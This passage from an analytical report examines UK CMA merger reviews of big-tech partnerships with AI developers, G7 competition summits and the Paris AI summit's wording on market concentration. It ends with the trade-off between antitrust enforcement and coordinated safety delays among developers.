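It also said that companies might have designed some deals to avoid merger control, and promised to test more of them against the existing rules.

UK merger law applies when one company gains at least "material influence" over another's commercial policy. The next level is de facto control, the power to determine that policy, and the highest is legal control. A move to a higher level can count as a new merger. The deal must also be large enough. When the CMA reviewed the Anthropic deals, the target needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25 per cent of some product or service in the UK. The CMA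 has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, counted from completion or from when it learns the material facts, whichever is later.

### Five reviews

Microsoft made a €15 million investment, convertible into shares, in the French developer Mistral, according to MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*. The CMA closed the case in May 2024 because Microsoft had not gained material influence over Mistral (Fortune, 2024). Mistral also used Microsoft's computing power and sold models on its platform, but the CMA did not think these agreements made Mistral dependent on Microsoft.

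Microsoft hired most of the core team of the developer Inflection and gained access to its intellectual property. The CMA decided that this amounted to acquiring a business, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection had only a limited presence in the UK, according to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*. Future deals in which a company hires a team instead of buying its employer may therefore still face review.

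The CMA decided in September 2024 that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was too small to qualify for review under UK merger rules (*Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*). Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied at least 25 per cent. It did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

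*Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (CMA, 2024) found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat, other investors had similar or identical consultation rights, and Anthropic had several sources of money and computing. Internal documents showed frequent contact between the companies, but mostly about technical matters. This is fairly good evidence that Google did not direct Anthropic's policy in 2024. It is weaker evidence about Amazon, which was Anthropic's primary cloud provider.

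Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was the hardest case. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow. Altman returned within days. The CMA began to examine whether Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it.

In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (March 2025), the CMA concluded that Microsoft had not acquired de facto control of OpenAI. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave unless he returned. The CMA said Microsoft influenced these events but did not drive them. OpenAI had also found new investors and made deals that did not suit Microsoft.

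The CMA found that Microsoft had held "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI since 2019. Microsoft could put pressure on OpenAI through the computing power it supplied, and it had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property. In early 2023, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence, but later gave examples of how Microsoft used its leverage.

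It was too late for the CMA to review the influence Microsoft had acquired over OpenAI in 2019. The CMA had not investigated at the time because the sector was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. This is a weakness in merger control for AI, because an investor can gain influence while a developer is too small to attract attention, and the deadline for review may pass before the developer becomes important.

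TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that critics suspected government pressure to favour growth had affected the CMA's decision. The formal inquiry opened only a day before the decision, but this is weak evidence of pressure because the CMA had already been gathering information for 15 months. The change in the CMA's chair in January 2025 is more suggestive, but in the same month Microsoft gave up some control over OpenAI's computing, which gave the CMA a legal reason to close the case.

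The CMA cleared only the Inflection deal on competition grounds. It closed the other four cases for lack of jurisdiction, and stressed in the OpenAI decision that the lack of jurisdiction did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

### After the studies

The partnerships were already changing when the two agencies described them. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, including more than $1 billion from the investment firm Thrive Capital, and arranged $4.4 billion in bank credit. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, though OpenAI still had to run its API on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI also announced Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, which planned to invest an initial $100 billion.

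Anthropic moved closer to Amazon over the same period. Amazon's second $4 billion investment came in November 2024, and Anthropic made Amazon its primary partner for training as well as cloud services. Anthropic also agreed to train and run future models on Amazon's chips, which could make leaving more expensive. The agencies' findings on exclusivity and dependence have therefore held up differently for the two developers, and neither study is a reliable guide to the contracts in late 2026.

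In the United States, FTC staff listed six questions for further work in a blog post, including how cloud providers share information between their cloud, investment and AI teams, and whether they steer customers towards their own models. Ferguson then became responsible for the follow-up. He had opposed publishing the staff's concerns but shared the worry that incumbents might control AI developers. The court order against Google came from the older search case, not from its stake in Anthropic.

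## Whether the warnings reached international summits

Competition authorities raised their warnings at their own summits, and the head of the French authority repeated them at an event alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The Paris summit's declaration refers to avoiding "market concentration", but there is no known published request from a competition authority for that wording or for a place on the agenda.

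AI summits are the intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The G7's competition summits are separate and grew out of a French initiative in 2019, according to the Autorité de la concurrence (2024). When competition authorities meet with each other, they can compare cases and coordinate enforcement. An official who speaks at an AI summit reaches politicians and companies but commits nobody to anything. Asking to put concentration on the agenda would go further, because it would mean asking heads of government to deal with the problem themselves.

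Of the authorities' main documents, only the G7 communiqué of October 2024 came out of a competition summit. The CMA, the FTC's staff and the joint statement's signatories addressed companies or set out their own plans. The French authority made recommendations to governments, but none concerned a summit's agenda.

### The Rome communiqué

During Italy's G7 presidency in 2024, the Italian Competition Authority set up a working group on AI to prepare the discussion among the G7 competition authorities, which had a mandate from the G7's digital ministers. The Italian authority's *G7 Competition* describes the summit that followed in Rome on 3 and 4 October, where thirty-five delegates, including Americans, met behind closed doors. They discussed enforcement on the first day, starting from the working group's technical paper, and regulation on the second, starting from an OECD paper about the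 market power of large platforms.

Their *Digital Competition Communiqué* raises many of the same concerns as the joint statement of July 2024, including control of key inputs, partnerships, collusion through algorithms and talent. It also adds energy, which developers need to run their chips and which governments can influence far more than competition authorities can. The French authority planned to study energy in 2025, including whether models that need less computing would make it easier for new companies to enter the market.

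The communiqué also covers copyright, consumer protection and privacy. The delegates feared that these risks together could affect "the diversity of voices" and the reliability of public information. This concern is broader than price or quality, and competition law gives authorities few ways to address it directly.

Competition Bureau Canada's *Competition Bureau participates in G7 Summit on competition concerns* (2024) summarises the six principles that the delegates adopted:

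- **Fair competition:** AI markets stay open and fair.
- **Market entry and opportunity:** new companies can enter more easily.
- **Consumer choice and interests:** people get clear and correct information.
- **Interoperability:** AI systems work with one another.
- **Innovation:** conditions favour new ideas, technologies and business models.
- **Transparency and accountability:** AI companies answer for what they do.

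These resemble the principles of the CMA and the joint statement, and are just as general. But the communiqué widened the agreement, because Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan had not signed the joint statement, and the Rome delegations included government policymakers as well as enforcement officials.

The delegates came closest to claiming a place on the wider political agenda in paragraph 20, where they stressed "the importance of the competition voice in broader AI policymaking". In paragraph 19, they named three forums for international cooperation: the International Competition Network (an association of competition agencies), the OECD and UN Trade and Development. They did not name the AI summits, although the Paris summit was four months away.

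The choice is understandable because competition officials already had a place in these forums. Benoît Cœuré, president of the French authority, became chair of the OECD's Competition Committee in 2024, according to Global Competition Review's *Benoît Cœuré*. Paragraph 20 is therefore best read as a general request for influence over AI policy rather than for time at a particular summit.

### The G7 after Rome

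Canada hosted the next competition summit in Ottawa on 1 and 2 October 2025. It dealt mainly with algorithmic pricing, in which companies use software to set their prices. This subject overlaps with the joint statement's warning about collusion but has little to do with who controls foundation models. Competition Bureau Canada's *Canada hosts G7 Summit discussing competition issues related to algorithmic pricing* (2025) lists delegates from every G7 member except the United States and does not explain the absence.

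The University of Toronto's *G7 Competition Authorities and Policymakers' Meetings* lists communiqués for 2023 and 2024 but none for 2025. The G7 competition authorities instead updated a compendium of their work on digital markets, the *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025). It still covers generative AI, recording studies by the French and Japanese authorities and a European Commission workshop.

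Concentration returned to the programme under the French presidency of 2026. Cœuré had announced in Ottawa that France would host a competition meeting, and France chose key inputs into AI as its subject (Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 4 December). Those inputs were the first concern listed in the joint statement more than two years earlier.

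The G7's heads of government, who meet separately, discussed AI at Evian in France in June 2026. Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were due at a working lunch on the safe, rapid and effective deployment of AI. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere were also invited. Days earlier, the US government had barred non-Americans from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic had suspended the models for everyone. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, took this as a reason to "build out and diversify".

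This debate was about sovereignty, which is a different problem from concentration. A market with ten equally large American developers would not be concentrated, but one order from Washington could cut off the foreign customers of all ten. A European monopoly would protect Europeans from such an order but leave them with no choice of supplier. The two concerns lead to the same policy only when a new developer is both independent of Washington and good enough to compete.

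### What happened in Paris

France and India co-chaired the Paris AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Cœuré spoke on the second day at a Business Day at Station F, a start-up campus. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) describes the Business Day as a side event, among more than 100 others, while the heads of state and government held a separate session.

The Autorité de la concurrence's *Competition & AI* summarizes the talk. Cœuré welcomed DeepSeek as evidence that developers need not join an endless race for size, but said this was no excuse for inaction. He repeated the joint statement's argument for acting before a market tips, this time to an audience of companies and investors. His tone was more measured than it had been the previous June, when he told *Le Figaro* that generative AI could become an "antitrust museum of horrors".

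One of the six priorities in the summit's declaration is to help innovation in AI thrive by "enabling conditions for its development and avoiding market concentration", according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The same sentence covers industrial recovery, and it doesn't define concentration or specify who should prevent it. The measures that follow concern public-interest AI, energy and jobs. None covers mergers, cloud contracts or access to chips.

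The public-interest measure could still help indirectly, because it promises support for data, computing and model development outside the largest companies. President Emmanuel Macron launched a foundation called Current AI for this purpose. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* noted that Google was one of the foundation's core partners, so the project is not wholly independent of the companies it might offer an alternative to.

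Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union signed the declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, so three of the four agencies behind the joint statement belong to governments that didn't sign. Their refusal doesn't show that either government objected to the words on concentration. Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reported that Britain cited its national interest and the United States gave no official reason.

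The earlier summits had focused on safety. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 was about shared risks from advanced AI, and the Seoul Declaration of May 2024 added innovation and inclusion. Neither mentions market concentration. Paris also had many more signatories than Bletchley, with 29, or Seoul, with 11, by the count in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*.

### Where the wording came from

The Autorité de la concurrence's *Avis n° 24-A-05 du 28 juin 2024* (2024) mentions the summit, but the authority doesn't ask the summit to do anything in the opinion's ten proposals. This opinion is the most likely place to find such a request, because the authority published it less than eight months before France hosted the summit. In paragraph 338, the authority calls for countries to coordinate their AI initiatives so that these don't create distortions or extra costs for companies, and describes the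 summit as an opportunity to strengthen the global governance of AI. Its concern there is conflicting rules. The authority addressed the ten proposals mainly to the European Commission and French public bodies, and its 2026 recommendations on AI agents to public authorities and companies.

Cœuré's talk is also unlikely to be the source of the wording, because EU governments had received a text for adoption by 7 February, four days before he spoke (Council of the European Union, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025).

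The French government had its own reasons to raise the issue of market concentration. Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018, and by July 2024 France was calling for an open ecosystem without the concentration that had protected large American companies from challengers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* listed "fighting market concentration" among the subjects leaders should be able to discuss.

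The subject also came up in the summit's working group on governance, which brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups over seven months. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, lists competition among the issues that AI raises and market structure among the newer issues that need attention.

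The authority may still have had some influence. Officials from the French government's enterprise directorate gave evidence for the 2024 opinion, so at least part of the government knew its analysis well. But this doesn't show that the authority made a request to the government, which was already interested in the subject before the opinion.

### Whether summits should take it up

One reason for summits to discuss concentration is that the companies operate across borders. A cloud provider may have its headquarters in one country, its data centres in a second and a developer that depends on it in a third. The G7 authorities gave this as a reason to work together, but most of the countries that signed in Paris are outside the G7.

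Governments also have powers that competition authorities lack. They buy AI for hospitals, schools and tax offices, and they pay for research computers. If they choose systems they can move to another supplier, they create demand for alternatives without proving that anyone broke the law. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Computer Weekly that without alternatives governments could pay "extortionate rents to a few technology companies for a generation". Nyalleng Moorosi of the Distributed AI Research Institute pointed out that even a public AI project may run on a private company's cloud, under a contract that is hard to leave.

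Public money can also increase concentration. A government that subsidises a new data centre adds computing capacity, but much of the subsidy may go to the dominant chip supplier. This is a good reason to discuss competition at the meetings where governments announce such investments. European governments and companies committed about €200 billion to AI around the Paris summit.

The first objection to summits addressing concentration is that it could compromise the authorities' independence. An authority has to decide each case on its evidence, and a company under investigation could claim that a political declaration had prejudged the outcome. The signatories of the joint statement kept their decisions sovereign even from one another. A summit could avoid most of this problem by limiting itself to procurement and public investment and not addressing individual companies.

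Crowded agendas are a more practical obstacle. The Paris summit had five themes, and concentration was mentioned in only part of one sentence. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said people could express their anger about concentration more freely at fringe events. A competition summit with 35 delegates and a technical paper can discuss the subject in much more depth, but it has no money to fund data centres.

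### Rivalry, safety and antitrust relief

Another objection is that more competition could make AI less safe. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) described the Paris summit as a turn away from the safety focus of earlier AI policy. Such criticism often uses "competition" to mean a race between countries or companies, which antitrust enforcement need not encourage. But antitrust enforcement and such races are connected, because a company with strong rivals loses more from a delay.

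Suppose two developers are deciding whether to postpone a model for three months of safety testing. Each values the testing at $200 million. If both wait, each loses $50 million in sales and ends up $150 million better off. If only one waits, it loses $500 million in sales to its rival and ends up $300 million worse off. Each developer therefore does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both waited than if neither did.

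An enforceable agreement would solve the problem, and would be easier to reach between two developers than among ten. That is the best safety argument for tolerating some concentration. But customers would have to trust that the developers were delaying for safety, because the same agreement could let the developers avoid improving their products or cutting their prices.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need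 to wait for one.

Public statements in favour of the same policy are weak evidence of an agreement, since each company may hold that view independently. But the lawsuit shows why a developer might want legal protection before discussing release dates with a rival. Exchanging test results is much easier to defend, because it can improve safety without restricting what anyone sells.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could specify which safety information developers may share while leaving agreements on prices or output open to challenge. But it would not get two reluctant rivals to wait. A government could do that by requiring the same tests of every developer, which would remove the need for a private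 agreement. A summit could help if the developers were in different countries.
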